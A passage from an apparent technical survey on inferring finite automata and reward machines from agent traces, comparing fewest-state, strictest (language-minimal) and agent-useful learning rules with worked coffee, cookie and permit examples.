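This prior treats decorations differently from one with free self-loops. In the designer's machine, d leads to the failure sink from three of the four states. With α = 1 and equally popular states, that column of the table is 45 times as probable as one in which d loops on every state. With free self-loops, the column of loops is more probable. Both priors favour simple automata, but under this one an unfamiliar event probably has the same result everywhere, while under the prior with free self-loops it probably changes nothing.

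Pfau and colleagues tested the method on three artificial grammars with up to seven states, and the average number of states in the posterior approached the true number as the data grew. They also trained it on about 10,000 characters of *Alice in Wonderland* and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next character. Averaging over many automata gave a perplexity of 5.13, better than the 5.46 for the single most probable automaton. On mouse DNA, both gave 3.72. Neither dataset involved labelled tasks.

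Later work has mostly kept these two lines of research separate. The survey in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* describes Bayesian inference over automata as separate from decision processes. It adds that the Bayesian method for reward machines in the coffee gridworld is not guaranteed to identify the right machine.

### Asking instead of choosing

A learner can also use a posterior to choose which question to ask. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) uses the template and likelihood of Shah and colleagues to train robots interactively. In *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* (2022), the robot performs the execution that would most reduce its uncertainty, and users taught it to set a dinner table using only five task executions.

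A learner can ask useful questions without calculating a full posterior. The language-model version of DISS finds two of the smallest consistent DFAs and asks the language model about a trace on which they disagree. Letting the language model answer "unsure" improved the results, because forced answers had led to unjustified features in the DFA. In the coffee task, "dco" is a good trace to ask about because about half of the machines that fit the first sample accept it.

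## The case for the strictest automaton the data allow

Under most of the rules so far, a learner that has never seen a decoration break can easily return a machine that ignores decorations. A conservative learner instead treats anything unfamiliar as a failure unless the observed successes support accepting it.

This default makes most sense where failures are rare or hard to collect. Besides self-driving cars, *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) gives the example of medical devices, where collecting failures could harm people. A conservative learner tends to make its machine too strict rather than too permissive, and data containing only successes can correct only the first error. Sooner or later someone succeeds in a way that an overly strict machine rejects, whereas an overly permissive machine accepts every success.

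Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the same policy for training powerful AI systems. His entry on the website Arbital describes drawing a relatively simple boundary that includes some example burritos and as few other things as possible. The page *conservative concept* on the forum LessWrong explains why. If a system learns the simplest boundary, its designers must supply enough negative examples to exclude every dangerous burrito, and an example poisoned with botulinum may not teach the system to exclude burritos poisoned with ricin. Similarly, an engineer who chooses the automaton with the fewest states may need a failed episode for every kind of fragile object in the building.

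### Why strictness needs a limit on size

Strictness alone leads back to memorisation, because the strictest machine for any finite set of successes accepts exactly those traces. Generalising from successes is also risky in principle. As Denis recounts, E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every language in a class from successes alone if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, as the class of DFA languages does. A learner that sees "co", "cco", "ccco" and so on might at some point conclude that any number of coffee visits is allowed. If the true task accepts only the traces seen so far, no further success would reveal the mistake. But a learner that never draws this conclusion fails whenever the true task does allow any number.

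Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko proposed a way round this in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (2019). The engineer sets a maximum number of states, n. Among the consistent machines with at most n states, the learner looks for a language-minimal one, meaning that no other machine in that group accepts a proper subset of its traces. The number of states is limited but not minimized, so with n = 4 the learner doesn't prefer three states to four.

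The limit makes identification possible because it leaves only finitely many candidates, as in JIRP's convergence proof. If the designer's machine is one of them and every trace it accepts eventually appears in the sample, then after finitely many traces every remaining candidate accepts everything the designer's machine accepts. The designer's machine is the strictest of these.

Dana Angluin found the general condition in 1980, and *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (2026) restates it. Each language needs a telltale, a finite set of its traces that no smaller language in the class fully contains. In a finite class every language has one, because one trace is enough to rule out each smaller language.

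### One success and two limits

Suppose the sample contains one success, "co", and no failures. With a limit of n = 4 states, the learner can build a machine that accepts only "co", using one state for the start, one for having coffee, one for the delivery and one as a sink for everything else. Every consistent machine accepts "co", so this is the only language-minimal one, and a higher limit would give the same result.

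With n = 3, the learner must drop one of those four states. If it keeps the sink, it must merge two of the other three, which gives three language-minimal machines.

| States merged | Accepted traces | Clash with the designer's intention |
|---|---|---|
| start and has coffee | "o", "co", "cco", … | accepts an office visit without coffee |
| has coffee and done | "c", "co", "coo", … | accepts coffee that never reaches the office |
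| start and done | the empty trace, "co", "coco", … | accepts an agent that has done nothing |

None of these three machines accepts only a subset of the traces that another accepts, so we cannot use strictness to choose between them. All three reject every trace with a broken decoration, but each is permissive in some other way.

If the learner drops the sink instead, an agent can still succeed from every remaining state. The symbol d must then lead to one of those states, so the machine accepts "dco", "do" or "d", depending on where d leads from the start. At least 432 of these machines are also language-minimal, namely those in which o leads to the accepting state only from the coffee state and "co" leads there only from the start. Any machine that accepted a subset of the traces of one of them would have to match it state by state. The two conditions leave two options for each of four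 transitions and three for each of the three transitions on d, which gives 2⁴ × 3³ = 432 machines.

Strictness excludes the machine that accepts everything and the three-state copy of the designer's machine that ignores decorations. Changing that copy so that c leads from its accepting state back to the start gives a machine that still accepts "co" but no longer accepts "coc", and it accepts nothing new.

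Adding rejected traces can lead to a worse choice of machine when the limit n is too low. The three rejected traces in the first coffee sample (the empty trace, "c" and "o") rule out exactly the three machines in the table. With n = 3, every remaining machine lets the agent break a decoration and still succeed.

Whether the learner generalises at all thus depends on the state limit n, which cannot be determined from the sample. When failures are available, a fewest-state learner raises the limit until some machine fits, but when there are only successes, a one-state machine already fits. Avellaneda and Petrenko describe the limit as setting the degree of approximation. An engineer could choose n by minimising total description length, which also penalises permissive machines, but would then need a code for describing the machine and the data.

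A second successful trace, "oco", shows how the limit on states forces generalisation. A machine that accepts only "co" and "oco" needs five states, so with n = 4 the learner must accept something more. One language-minimal machine sends the first o back to the start, which allows any number of office visits before the coffee, as the designer intended. Another sends that o to the coffee state and lets c loop there, so it also accepts "oo", two office visits without coffee. With n = 5 the learner returns the machine that accepts only the two traces.

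### Three ways to find a strictest machine

Avellaneda and Petrenko find a language-minimal machine by inventing failures and giving them to an ordinary SAT-based learner. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, spell out a loop of this kind for logical formulas. For automata, it would run as follows:

1. Start with the machine that accepts everything and an empty list of failures.
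2. Ask the solver for a machine within the limit that accepts every success and rejects every trace on the list.
3. If the new machine accepts a proper subset of the current machine's traces, adopt it. Add to the list a trace that only the old machine accepts.
4. If the new machine accepts a trace that the current one rejects, discard the new machine and add that trace to the list.
5. If the two machines accept the same traces, exclude the new one from later searches.
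6. Stop when the solver finds no other machine.

In many rounds, the original algorithm produces a machine no stricter than the current one. Roy and colleagues avoid this by building the comparison into the SAT formula. Their extra clauses simulate the two machines in parallel and require the old one to accept every trace the new one accepts, plus at least one trace of length at most n² that the new one rejects. Each new machine therefore accepts a strict subset of the traces the last one accepted. For "co" with n = 4, one possible chain starts with all traces, then drops those with a decoration, then keeps only coffee visits followed by one office visit, and ends with "co" alone.

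To compare the two methods, Roy and colleagues generated 28 random DFAs with two to ten states and drew 1,000 accepted words from each. On average, the chain needed 14% as many rounds as the loop but took 9% longer, because each round was harder to solve. The comparison did not measure whether either method recovered the original DFA.

Roy and colleagues ran a related test that gives some idea of accuracy. They drew 10,000 words from each of 12 common patterns in linear temporal logic and compared a partly symbolic method with the counterexample loop. The partly symbolic method found a formula at least as strict as the original for five patterns, and the loop did so for three. The faster method capped the length of the words it used to compare formulas, so it could not guarantee a strictest one.

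Bordais and Neider count the traces of length up to 2n − 2 that each machine accepts and choose a machine with the lowest count, rather than comparing languages directly. This works because two DFAs with different languages differ on some trace no longer than their combined number of states minus 2, a slightly sharper bound than the one in JIRP's convergence proof. If another machine within the limit accepted a proper subset of the chosen machine's traces, it would reject at least one of the counted traces that the chosen machine accepts and accept no new ones, so the chosen machine would not have the lowest count.

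Counting accepted traces only up to a length below 2n − 2 is not enough in general. For example, with a single symbol a, the successful trace "aa" and n = 4, a cycle of four states can accept traces of length 2, 6, 10 and so on, while another four-state machine accepts only "aa". Both accept exactly one trace of length 5 or less, so they first differ at length 6, which is 2n − 2.

Bordais and Neider prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some machine within the limit accepts all the successes and at most k traces of the counted lengths. Checking a proposed machine is easy, because one can count accepted traces state by state without listing them. A learner can therefore use a SAT solver to find the minimum k by binary search. With three symbols and n = 4, there are 1,093 traces to count, so the search takes about 11 solver calls. The best known bound for the descending chain is exponential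 in n. But the hardness result covers only the minimum count, so finding a language-minimal machine another way might be easier.

Bordais and Neider implemented the count with an integer-programming solver, but in practice it was much slower than the older method, the chain, which never took more than about 20 steps on the same 28 samples. They had more success with a quick search that generates random machines and changes one transition at a time to lower the count. The chain can then start from the result instead of from the machine that accepts everything. On ten hard cases, the chain ran much faster from the new start in five and gained nothing in the other five. When the time for the quick search is included, the combination was much faster than the chain alone in three cases.

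Counting also breaks ties, but the result is not always sensible. With "co" and n = 3, the machine that merges the start with *done* has the lowest count, because it accepts only three traces of length up to 4. The other two machines in the table accept four, and any machine without a sink accepts at least nine. The learner therefore returns a machine in which the task is complete before the agent moves. With "co", "oco" and n = 4, the machine that allows extra office visits before the coffee has a lower count than the one that accepts "oo". It accepts five traces of length up to 6, and the other accepts ten.

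### Tight formulas

The same problem arises when the learner returns a formula instead of an automaton. Neider and Roy point out that the smallest formula consistent with a set of successes is "true". For continuous measurements such as speed, a common score called robustness makes the problem worse, because it is higher for formulas that the data satisfy by a wide margin.

*TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that slows to a speed of 8 within six seconds of starting a turn. The engineer supplies a template, "after a turn begins, the speed falls to α or below within six seconds", and the learner chooses α. The data satisfy the claim by a margin of 0 for α = 8, 2 for α = 10 and 992 for α = 1,000, so a learner that maximises this margin, called robustness, picks the weakest claim available.

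TeLEx instead looks for an ε-tight formula, one that holds on every trace but fails on at least one if its parameters change by up to ε. It gives a simple inequality with margin r the score

1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r),

where β controls how sharp the peak is. With β = 10, the score is 0 at the boundary, peaks at about 2.2 when the margin is 0.24, and then falls to 0.36 at a margin of 2 and 0.001 at 992. The learner therefore chooses α ≈ 8.24, and a larger β brings it closer to 8. The score is smooth, so a standard optimiser can follow its slope, which made the search 30 to 100 times faster than a method that did not use slopes.

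Much like the limit on states, the template determines what the learner can generalise to. Tight solutions need not be unique either, because a learner can often tighten one parameter only by loosening another. In the 2019 journal version, Jha and colleagues added a method that also builds the formula's structure.

Tightening parameters numerically is less reliable than searching with a SAT solver, which always returns a machine that accepts every success. *TeLEx*'s guarantee applies only if the optimiser ends with a non-negative score. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) tested three templates on 20 trajectories around an obstacle in a corridor. One template, which split the time into two periods with a separate box for each, produced a formula that none of the trajectories satisfied.

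### Routes nobody demonstrated

The obvious objection to a strict machine is that it rejects legitimate ways of doing the task that nobody has demonstrated. The machine that memorises "co", for example, rejects "oco". *TeLEx* gives an example from real data. From 221 seconds of driving in California, it learned that the car's speed stays at or below 22.01 whenever the steering angle exceeds 0.2 in either direction. A safe turn at 22.1 would violate that rule.

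Defenders can reply that such errors are less harmful and easier to correct. One demonstration of "oco" forces the learner to accept it, whereas only a failure can correct a machine that accepts "dco". The difference in harm can justify rejecting even a trace that will probably succeed. Under the priors in the previous section, "dco" had a roughly 60 per cent probability of success. Rejecting it is still better if wrongly accepting a broken decoration is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly rejecting a success.

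This reply supports caution about decorations more than it supports strictness in general. Crossing the coffee square twice is almost certainly harmless, yet the machine that accepts only "co" rejects "cco" as well as "dco". A learner that knew how bad it would be to wrongly accept each trace could treat the two differently, but language-minimality compares only sets of traces. The reply also depends on new successes continuing to arrive, which is doubtful if they come from an agent that trains on the strict machine and keeps to the routes that machine accepts.

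A teacher can supply the missing successes. A conservative learner could start from "co" and ask about "cco", "oco" and "dco", as the learners discussed in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) ask people about behaviour that separates the remaining formulas. The three answers would distinguish the harmless detours from the broken decoration without anyone having to break a decoration.

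## The case for the automaton that best serves the agent

The rules discussed so far are based on how an automaton classifies traces. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead judge a reward machine by the memory it gives the agent. This matters most when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, because situations that look the same may then require different actions. The smallest machine that reproduces the rewards can be useless to the agent in such an environment.

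### Three machines for one cookie

The main example is the cookie domain, in which a hallway connects an orange, a blue and a green room. When the agent presses a button in the orange room, a cookie appears at random in the blue or the green room. The agent receives a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. It sees only what is in its current room. The symbols record which room the agent is in, whether that room contains a cookie, and whether the agent has just pressed the button or eaten a cookie.

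A reward machine with one state predicts every reward correctly, since it only has to output 1 when the agent eats a cookie and 0 otherwise. JIRP looks for a new machine only after the current one predicts a reward incorrectly, so it would keep this one forever. But the hallway looks the same before and after the agent presses the button, so with a single state the agent can't tell whether to head for the button or for a cookie.

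Three states are enough for an optimal policy. In the first, the agent goes to press the button. In the second, it checks the blue room, and in the third, it goes to the green room. The machine moves from the second state to the third when the agent finds the blue room empty.

A four-state machine records everything the agent can know about the cookie: there is none, it is in one of the two rooms, it is in the green room, or it is in the blue room. The three-state machine uses the same state when the cookie is known to be in the blue room and when it could be in either room, because the agent should go to the blue room in both cases.

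Toro Icarte and colleagues would accept a three-state machine, but they see no practical way to search for one directly, because a learner would have to compute an optimal policy for every candidate to compare them. They therefore look for a machine that predicts what the agent will observe next. In this domain, that machine has four states.

### Perfect reward machines

Let h be the agent's whole history of observations and actions, ending with its current observation o and the action a that it now takes. Let x be the machine's current state, r the reward that follows and o′ the next observation. A reward machine is perfect if, for every history that any policy can produce,

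Pr(o′, r | h) = Pr(o′, r | o, x, a).

Given the current observation, the machine's state and the action, the rest of the history does not improve the prediction of the next observation and reward.

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, with a perfect machine, the best policy that uses only the current observation and the machine's state does as well as the best policy that uses the whole history. They also show that a perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many belief states and there is a symbol for every pair of action and observation. A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden facts, given everything the agent has observed. One such machine has one state for each belief state the agent can reach.

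An agent can choose the best action without a perfect machine, as the three-state machine shows. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) ranks conditions on an agent's memory from strongest to weakest. A memory that predicts the next observation and reward also predicts its own next state, and a memory that predicts its own next state and the reward is enough to determine the value of every action. The reverse implications do not hold in general. The three-state machine does not meet even the weakest condition, because it determines the best action but not its value. A trip to the blue room is worth more when the cookie is certain to be there.

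A perfect machine may therefore record a lot that the agent doesn't need. If a lamp in the hallway lit up on every third visit, a perfect machine would have to count visits as well as track the cookie. That would take 12 states instead of four, although the lamp has nothing to do with the reward.

### Counting what can happen next

Predicting full observations is expensive, especially when they are images, so the learner predicts only symbols. For each machine state u and symbol σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of symbols that follow σ in the traces while the machine is in u. The learner chooses the machine that minimises

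Σ log |N(x_t, σ_t)|

over all steps t of all traces, where x_t is the machine's state and σ_t the symbol at step t. The machine may have at most u_max states. With logarithms to base 2, each term is the number of bits needed to specify the next symbol if all the symbols in N are equally likely.

Suppose the agent leaves the hallway to press the button, returns and finds the green room empty, then returns again and finds the cookie in the blue room. If the learner removes consecutive repeated symbols, the three machines differ only in how many symbols can follow the hallway. The one-state machine always allows five: the orange room, and the green and blue rooms, each with or without a cookie. Before the button press, the larger machines allow only three, because they rule out a cookie in either room. After the agent finds the green room empty, only the four-state machine rules anything out.

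| Machine | Possible symbols at each exit from the hallway | Total in bits | Supports an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| one state | 5, 5, 5 | 7.0 | no |
| three states | 3, 5, 5 | 6.2 | yes |
| four states | 3, 5, 3 | 5.5 | yes |

Unlike a two-part code, this sum includes no bits for the machine itself, so only the cap limits the machine's size. In tests on cookie traces with 1,000 steps of experience, raising the cap from five states to ten reduced the lowest average sum from 12.6 to 6.5. With a million steps, it made almost no difference (26,463 against 26,462). The extra states had mostly fitted accidents of the small sample. In another domain, 2-keys, the higher cap still reduced the sum at a million steps, from 24,397 to 23,353. This makes sense because the perfect machine for that domain has seven states. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues built it by hand in the 2019 conference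 version, *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*.

According to the main theorem about this objective, any perfect machine within the cap minimises the sum, given unlimited traces from a policy that keeps trying every action. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference (2019) suspected that the sum doesn't match the definition of a perfect machine, and a small example supports this. Suppose an agent walks around four squares in a fixed order and can see which square it is on, while the symbols on the squares are a, b, a and c. A one-state machine is perfect, because the current square determines the next one. But a two-state machine that records whether b or c came last has a lower sum, because its state determines which symbol follows each a. The theorem holds if the symbols are as informative as the observations, but often they aren't.

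Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a machine can also minimise the sum without being perfect. In their gravity domain, a force usually drags the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button turns the force off. Pressing the button changes how likely each outcome is but not which outcomes are possible, so recording the press does not lower the sum.

The coffee task shows a similar problem, because the sum ignores rewards. The learner chooses the transitions first and then sets each reward output to the average reward observed there. Having the coffee changes the reward for reaching the office, but not which of the events c, o and d can come next. A one-state machine therefore does as well on this objective as the designer's machine. Adding the reward to the symbols would fix this. In the cookie domain, the symbol for eating a cookie already indicates the reward.

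### The experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the method on the cookie domain and two others with the same layout. In the symbol domain, the orange room shows a symbol and sometimes an arrow, and the agent must reach the matching symbol in the right room. It receives 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. In 2-keys, the agent must open two doors to reach coffee, but can carry only one key at a time. Every move has a 5 per cent chance of failing.

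The learner began with 200,000 random steps and chose a machine with at most ten states. It then trained a neural network on the observations and the machine's state, and searched for a better machine whenever it saw a symbol that the current one had ruled out. This simple local search changed one transition at a time and restarted when it got stuck. Among four methods tested with a ten-minute limit, it found the best solution on 85 of 120 problems, while an exact constraint solver did so on 60, including ties.

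Of the four baselines, DDQN received the last ten observations, while A3C, ACER and PPO used a recurrent neural network as memory. All four also received the event labels. The new method reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close in the symbol domain. In 2-keys, it did considerably better with a separate network for each machine state than with a single network. The baselines beat a random policy but made little progress in any domain. This was despite a comparison that favoured them, since it used their best run at each point but the new method's median over 30 runs.

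One NeurIPS reviewer called the experiments weak and objected that no baseline built a model of the environment, although this method in effect does. No baseline used a smallest reward machine either, so the results support giving the agent a reward machine as memory but don't directly compare rules for choosing the machine. In the cookie domain, the result of that comparison is easy to predict, because the smallest machine has only one state, which adds nothing to the current observation.

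### When the smallest machine is enough

The fewest-state rule is still defensible in fully observed environments, where the next observation depends only on the current one and the action. Any machine that outputs the right rewards on every attainable trace is then perfect, including the smallest such machine. In the office, for example, the agent sees which square it is on, and the machine must record whether the agent has the coffee to output the right rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues accept that looking for the smallest machine makes sense in this setting.

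*Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) learns a machine in this setting without a labelling function. Its learner looks for conflicts, which are cases where the same move between the same two places earned different rewards. It adds machine states until no conflicts remain, and among the smallest machines it chooses the one with the fewest edges between different states. In the cookie domain, it would find no conflicts in what the agent observes, because eating a cookie always earns 1.

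Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, offer a test that also covers partly observed environments. They call a reward structurally dense if at least one machine reproduces its expected total under every policy, and every machine that does so is perfect. For such a reward, the smallest of these machines is safe to use. The cookie reward fails the test because the one-state machine reproduces its expected total under every policy but is not perfect.

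One of their tasks comes close to passing. The agent hears ten symbols from an alphabet of four and must repeat them in reverse. In a simplified model of the task, any adequate machine must therefore store the whole sequence. The smallest one would be enough, but it would need over a million states because there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences.

In another task, MysteryPath, the agent has to find an invisible path to a visible goal, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. A one-state machine reproduces the reward for reaching the goal without recording any of the path. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained agents with five kinds of recurrent network on this reward, and the agents succeeded in only 14 to 20 per cent of episodes. Rewarding each step of progress along the path raised the two best networks to 67 and 75 per cent. Equally frequent rewards for revisiting known squares left all five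 at 7 per cent or below. These agents used networks instead of automata, but the results fit the theory that a reward that can be reproduced without memory does little to help an agent learn what to remember.

### One machine for the reward, another for the world

In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) propose dividing the memory between two automata: a reward machine that predicts rewards and a transition machine that predicts the next observation. The agent chooses its actions from the current observation and the states of both.

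In their example, an agent has to fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in a third room. The smallest reward machine has two states, one for before the toilet visit and one for after. It predicts every reward but doesn't record whether the agent has the key, so the agent can't tell whether the door will open. A two-state transition machine records this. A single machine that tracked both the key and the toilet visit would need three states rather than four, because the agent can't reach the toilet without the key.

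This split restores minimality to each part, because the learner looks for the smallest transition machine that always predicts the next observation and the smallest reward machine that always predicts the reward. It uses a version of RPNI, the fast state-merging procedure. Wu and colleagues prove that this version finds a smallest machine if the sample covers every state and transition and contains evidence against every wrong merge. This strong condition explains how a fast method can solve a problem that is NP-hard in general.

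The second search depends on the first, however, because the learner adds the inferred transition machine's state to the observations before it infers the reward machine. Without that state, the reward machine may also have to track facts about the world. In a random 25 by 25 grid, the full method found seven transition states and two reward states, and an agent that used them learned an optimal policy. Without the added state, the learned reward machine had 15 states with 10,000 traces and 218 with 1,000. The reward machine that generated the data had three states. The full method may have found only two because one of the three was a terminal state.

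The method was also fast, taking 3.9 seconds on a 4 by 4 grid, compared with about 5,500 seconds for Hyde and Santos's method. But it requires a deterministic environment, which excludes the cookie domain.

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models*, had already built something like a transition machine for random environments. Their learner discards the rewards and merges two histories unless the probabilities of later observations differ significantly. This test could detect the button in the gravity domain because it compares how likely observations are, not just which ones are possible. But like the sum of Toro Icarte and colleagues, it can miss a fact that affects only the reward.

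### Is it still a description of the task?

A machine chosen for its usefulness may be a poor statement of what the designer wants. The task in the cookie domain is to eat cookies, and the one-state machine expresses exactly that. The four-state machine adds facts about where cookies appear, and someone checking it has to separate those facts from the goal. If the button later delivered cookies only to the blue room, the task would be the same, but much of the four-state machine would be obsolete. Hyde and Santos seek the smallest machine because they want "simple and interpretable models".

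Averaging rewards can make the problem worse. If a one-state machine for the coffee task averages the rewards for office visits with and without coffee, it outputs a fractional reward that the agent never receives.

Defenders can reply that the four states are readable as a record of what the agent knows about the cookie. The split also lets an engineer read the task from the reward machine alone, because the transition machine holds the other facts. This works well for the key and the sofa, where the reward machine records only the toilet visit. It works less well if the reward comes from entering the locked room. The reward machine then needs only one state, but its rewards depend on the transition machine's record of the key, so the engineer has to read both.

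Another option is to keep the smallest reward machine to define the task and give the agent a recurrent network as memory. But the network may not learn what it needs. On MysteryPath, when the agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal and for exploring, the best network still failed in 37 per cent of episodes.

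## Does counting states favour permissive tasks?

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues warn that their learner, ISA, tends to overgeneralise, so its automata can accept traces that are not successes. They say this happens because ISA looks for an automaton with the fewest states and because it learns only from traces that the agent can produce. If the first reason alone were enough, designers should expect any learner that minimises the number of states to make tasks too permissive.

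### What a small machine forgets

A fewest-state learner adds memory only when the sample requires it, so the machine it learns can lose any distinction between histories that the sample doesn't require. Many of the rules designers care about depend on such distinctions. To enforce a ban on breaking decorations, the machine has to record whether the agent has broken one. To enforce an order, it has to record whether the coffee came before the office, and to enforce a count, how many coffees the agent has collected.

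Suppose the agent must collect two coffees (c) before going to the office (o). The sample accepts "cco" and rejects the empty trace, "c" and "cc". A two-state machine can fit this sample by ignoring c and accepting at the first o, so it doesn't require any coffee. If the sample also rejects "o", the learner needs a third state, but every three-state machine that fits still accepts "co", a delivery with one coffee. The learner has to distinguish one coffee from two only when the sample also rejects "co", which requires a fourth state.

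### How many failures it takes to protect a decoration

In the original coffee task, a three-state machine cannot treat decorations correctly. In the machines that fit the first sample, d must lead from the start to one of the three states. If d leads back to the start, the machine accepts "dco". If it leads to the coffee state, the machine accepts "do", and if it leads to the accepting state, the machine accepts "d". The designer rejects all three traces.

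The table shows what happens as the sample gains these failures one at a time.

| Rejected traces added | Fewest states | Machines of that size that fit | Remaining errors about decorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1,458 | 918 accept "dco" |
| "dco" | 3 | 540 | all accept "d" or "do" |
| "dco", "do" | 3 | 216 | all accept "d" |
| "dco", "do", "d" | 4 | 101,376 | 29,952 accept "cdo" |

The designer's machine is among the candidates only in the last row. Even there, the sample contains no trace in which the agent breaks a decoration after collecting the coffee, so about 30 per cent of the machines accept "cdo", and another example of failure is needed to rule them out.

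Some machines in the second row are also too strict. One sends d to the coffee state and a second c back to the start, so a broken decoration counts as a cup of coffee and a second cup cancels the first. This machine accepts "do" but rejects "cco", in which the agent harmlessly crosses the coffee square twice. In the first row, 810 of the 1,458 machines (56 per cent) reject "cco", compared with 432 of the 540 (80 per cent) in the second. After one failure is added, most of the remaining machines are too strict about coffee, and all of them are still too permissive about decorations.

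### Learned automata that lost a requirement

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues illustrate the problem with an office building in which the agent cannot reach the office without first crossing a coffee square. No episode produces "o" without an earlier "c", so the sample lacks the rejected trace "o". Two states are enough for the remaining traces. ISA has no trace that shows the coffee is necessary, so it would learn an automaton that omits it.

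As with the decoration in the sealed room, the omission matters only if someone reuses the automaton elsewhere, in this case in a building where the office has another entrance. To avoid such cases, the researchers trained ISA on 50 randomly generated office grids at once. If even one grid has a route that bypasses the coffee, the agent can reach the office without coffee and fail, which provides the missing example.

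Their other example is harder to correct. Suppose the agent can also detect an event g, which occurs exactly when it completes the task. The smallest automaton can then accept whenever g occurs, regardless of the coffee and the office. It classifies every attainable trace correctly in every building, but it gives the agent no intermediate steps to aim for. Only an impossible trace, such as one where g occurs alone, could contradict it. ILASP, the rule learner inside ISA, can take impossible traces as negative examples, but the agent would first have to work out which traces are impossible in its environment.

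Both examples show how a requirement can disappear, but not how often it does. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues add that Toro Icarte and colleagues' learner avoids the problem because it looks for a machine that predicts events well rather than the smallest one. That is doubtful for the coffee task, where a one-state machine can score as well on prediction as the designer's machine.

A learned machine can also look wrong without having dropped anything. In the driving task of Xu and colleagues, the true reward machine has a sink state for traffic violations, such as stopping at an intersection on a priority road. In a typical run, their RPNI variant inferred a different machine, but the two agree on every attainable sequence. Exploration can produce many failures in this task, because a vehicle that reaches its destination after breaking a rule receives a reward of 0.

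### Swapping the labels

Counting states does not in itself favour accepting or rejecting. If we swap the accepting and rejecting states of a DFA, the new machine has the same number of states and accepts exactly the traces that the old one rejected. So if we swap all the labels in a sample, the fewest-state machines for the new sample are the old ones with their accepting and rejecting states swapped.

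Suppose a robot may go anywhere, but must not carry a parcel into the office without first obtaining a permit. Let c now stand for picking up the parcel, o for entering the office and d for obtaining the permit. The sample labels "co" as a violation and the empty trace, "c" and "o" as acceptable. These labels reverse those of the first coffee sample, so 1,458 three-state machines fit again, and 918 of them reject "dco", the delivery with a permit. All 1,458 wrongly reject at least one of "d", "do" and "dco". The learner misses the role of the permit for the same reason it missed that of the decoration, but this time the result is too strict.

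A strict error can also arise when the permissive machine needs no extra state. Suppose the designer of the coffee task would be equally happy with tea, but nobody has ever delivered it. A new symbol t for tea could lead to the same state as c. The first sample does not determine that transition, and 56 per cent of the three-state machines reject "to". If the solver turns unused transitions into self-loops, the machine ignores tea and always rejects "to".

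Choosing the automaton with the fewest states discards exceptions of every sort if the data don't record them. The task becomes more permissive when the lost exception is a prohibition, and stricter when it is a permit or an alternative way to succeed.

### When the errors lean towards permissiveness

The bias towards permissive tasks comes from conditions that often accompany state counting: accepting states that the automaton cannot leave, self-loops as the default transitions, and a shortage of failures in the sample.

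If success is permanent, so that the machine cannot leave its accepting state, only 54 three-state machines fit the first sample. Of these, 48 (89 per cent) accept "dco", compared with 63 per cent without the restriction. The difference is even larger on long traces. In all 54 machines, success can be reached from every state and cannot be undone, so a long random sequence of events almost certainly ends in acceptance. The designer's machine accepts only about a quarter of such sequences if the three events are equally likely, because c must occur before any d, and then o must occur before any d. For the parcel robot, where a violation is permanent, the same restriction makes the machines stricter.

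A self-loop keeps the agent in the same state, so it preserves any chance of success the agent already has. In the last row of the table, most four-state machines reject "cdo", but the one with the most self-loops accepts it because it ignores decorations once the agent has the coffee. Adding "cdo" to the sample as a negative example leaves two machines tied for the most self-loops, the designer's and one in which an agent that breaks a decoration after collecting the coffee loses the coffee but can fetch another. Adding "cdco" as a negative example leaves only the designer's machine. Preferring self-loops is therefore a permissive default for prohibitions, although it is a strict one for tea.

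With this default, the learner needs five failures in addition to the first sample: "d", "do", "dco", "cdo" and "cdco". ISA's dead-end label would reduce that number, because the learner would not have to infer from later failures that the damage is permanent. Two dead-end traces, "d" and "cd", would be enough to recover the designer's machine with self-loops. ISA used an average of 3.0 dead-end traces for its Coffee task. DISS had no dead-end label, which helps explain why it needed many conjectured failures to produce a sink.

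An assumption about repeated events also helps. Shehab and colleagues let the engineer require that an event that leads into a state never leads out of it, so a second coffee cannot cancel the first. Only 20 three-state machines meet this condition and fit the first sample. All of them accept "dco", so adding "dco" to the sample as a rejected example forces a fourth state.

ISA's training data give a rough measure of whether its automata err more by accepting too much or too little under the conditions that favour permissiveness. ISA adds a trace to its sample only when the current automaton misjudges it. In two of its test environments, the agent cannot fail permanently, so the automata have no rejecting state. Each unfinished trace in the sample is therefore one that an automaton wrongly accepted, and each successful trace is one that it failed to accept. We leave the first success out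 of the count because the initial automaton accepts nothing and so always misses it.

The table gives averages for four tasks. The first three are from CraftWorld, where the agent collects materials and takes them to workstations. In the fourth, from WaterWorld, the agent must touch a red ball and then a green one, and must also touch a blue one at any point.

| Task | Unfinished traces accepted | Successes missed |
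|---|---|---|
| make a plank | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| get gold | 28.5 | 1.2 |
| get a gem | 115.6 | 0.2 |
| red then green, and blue | 33.0 | 14.4 |

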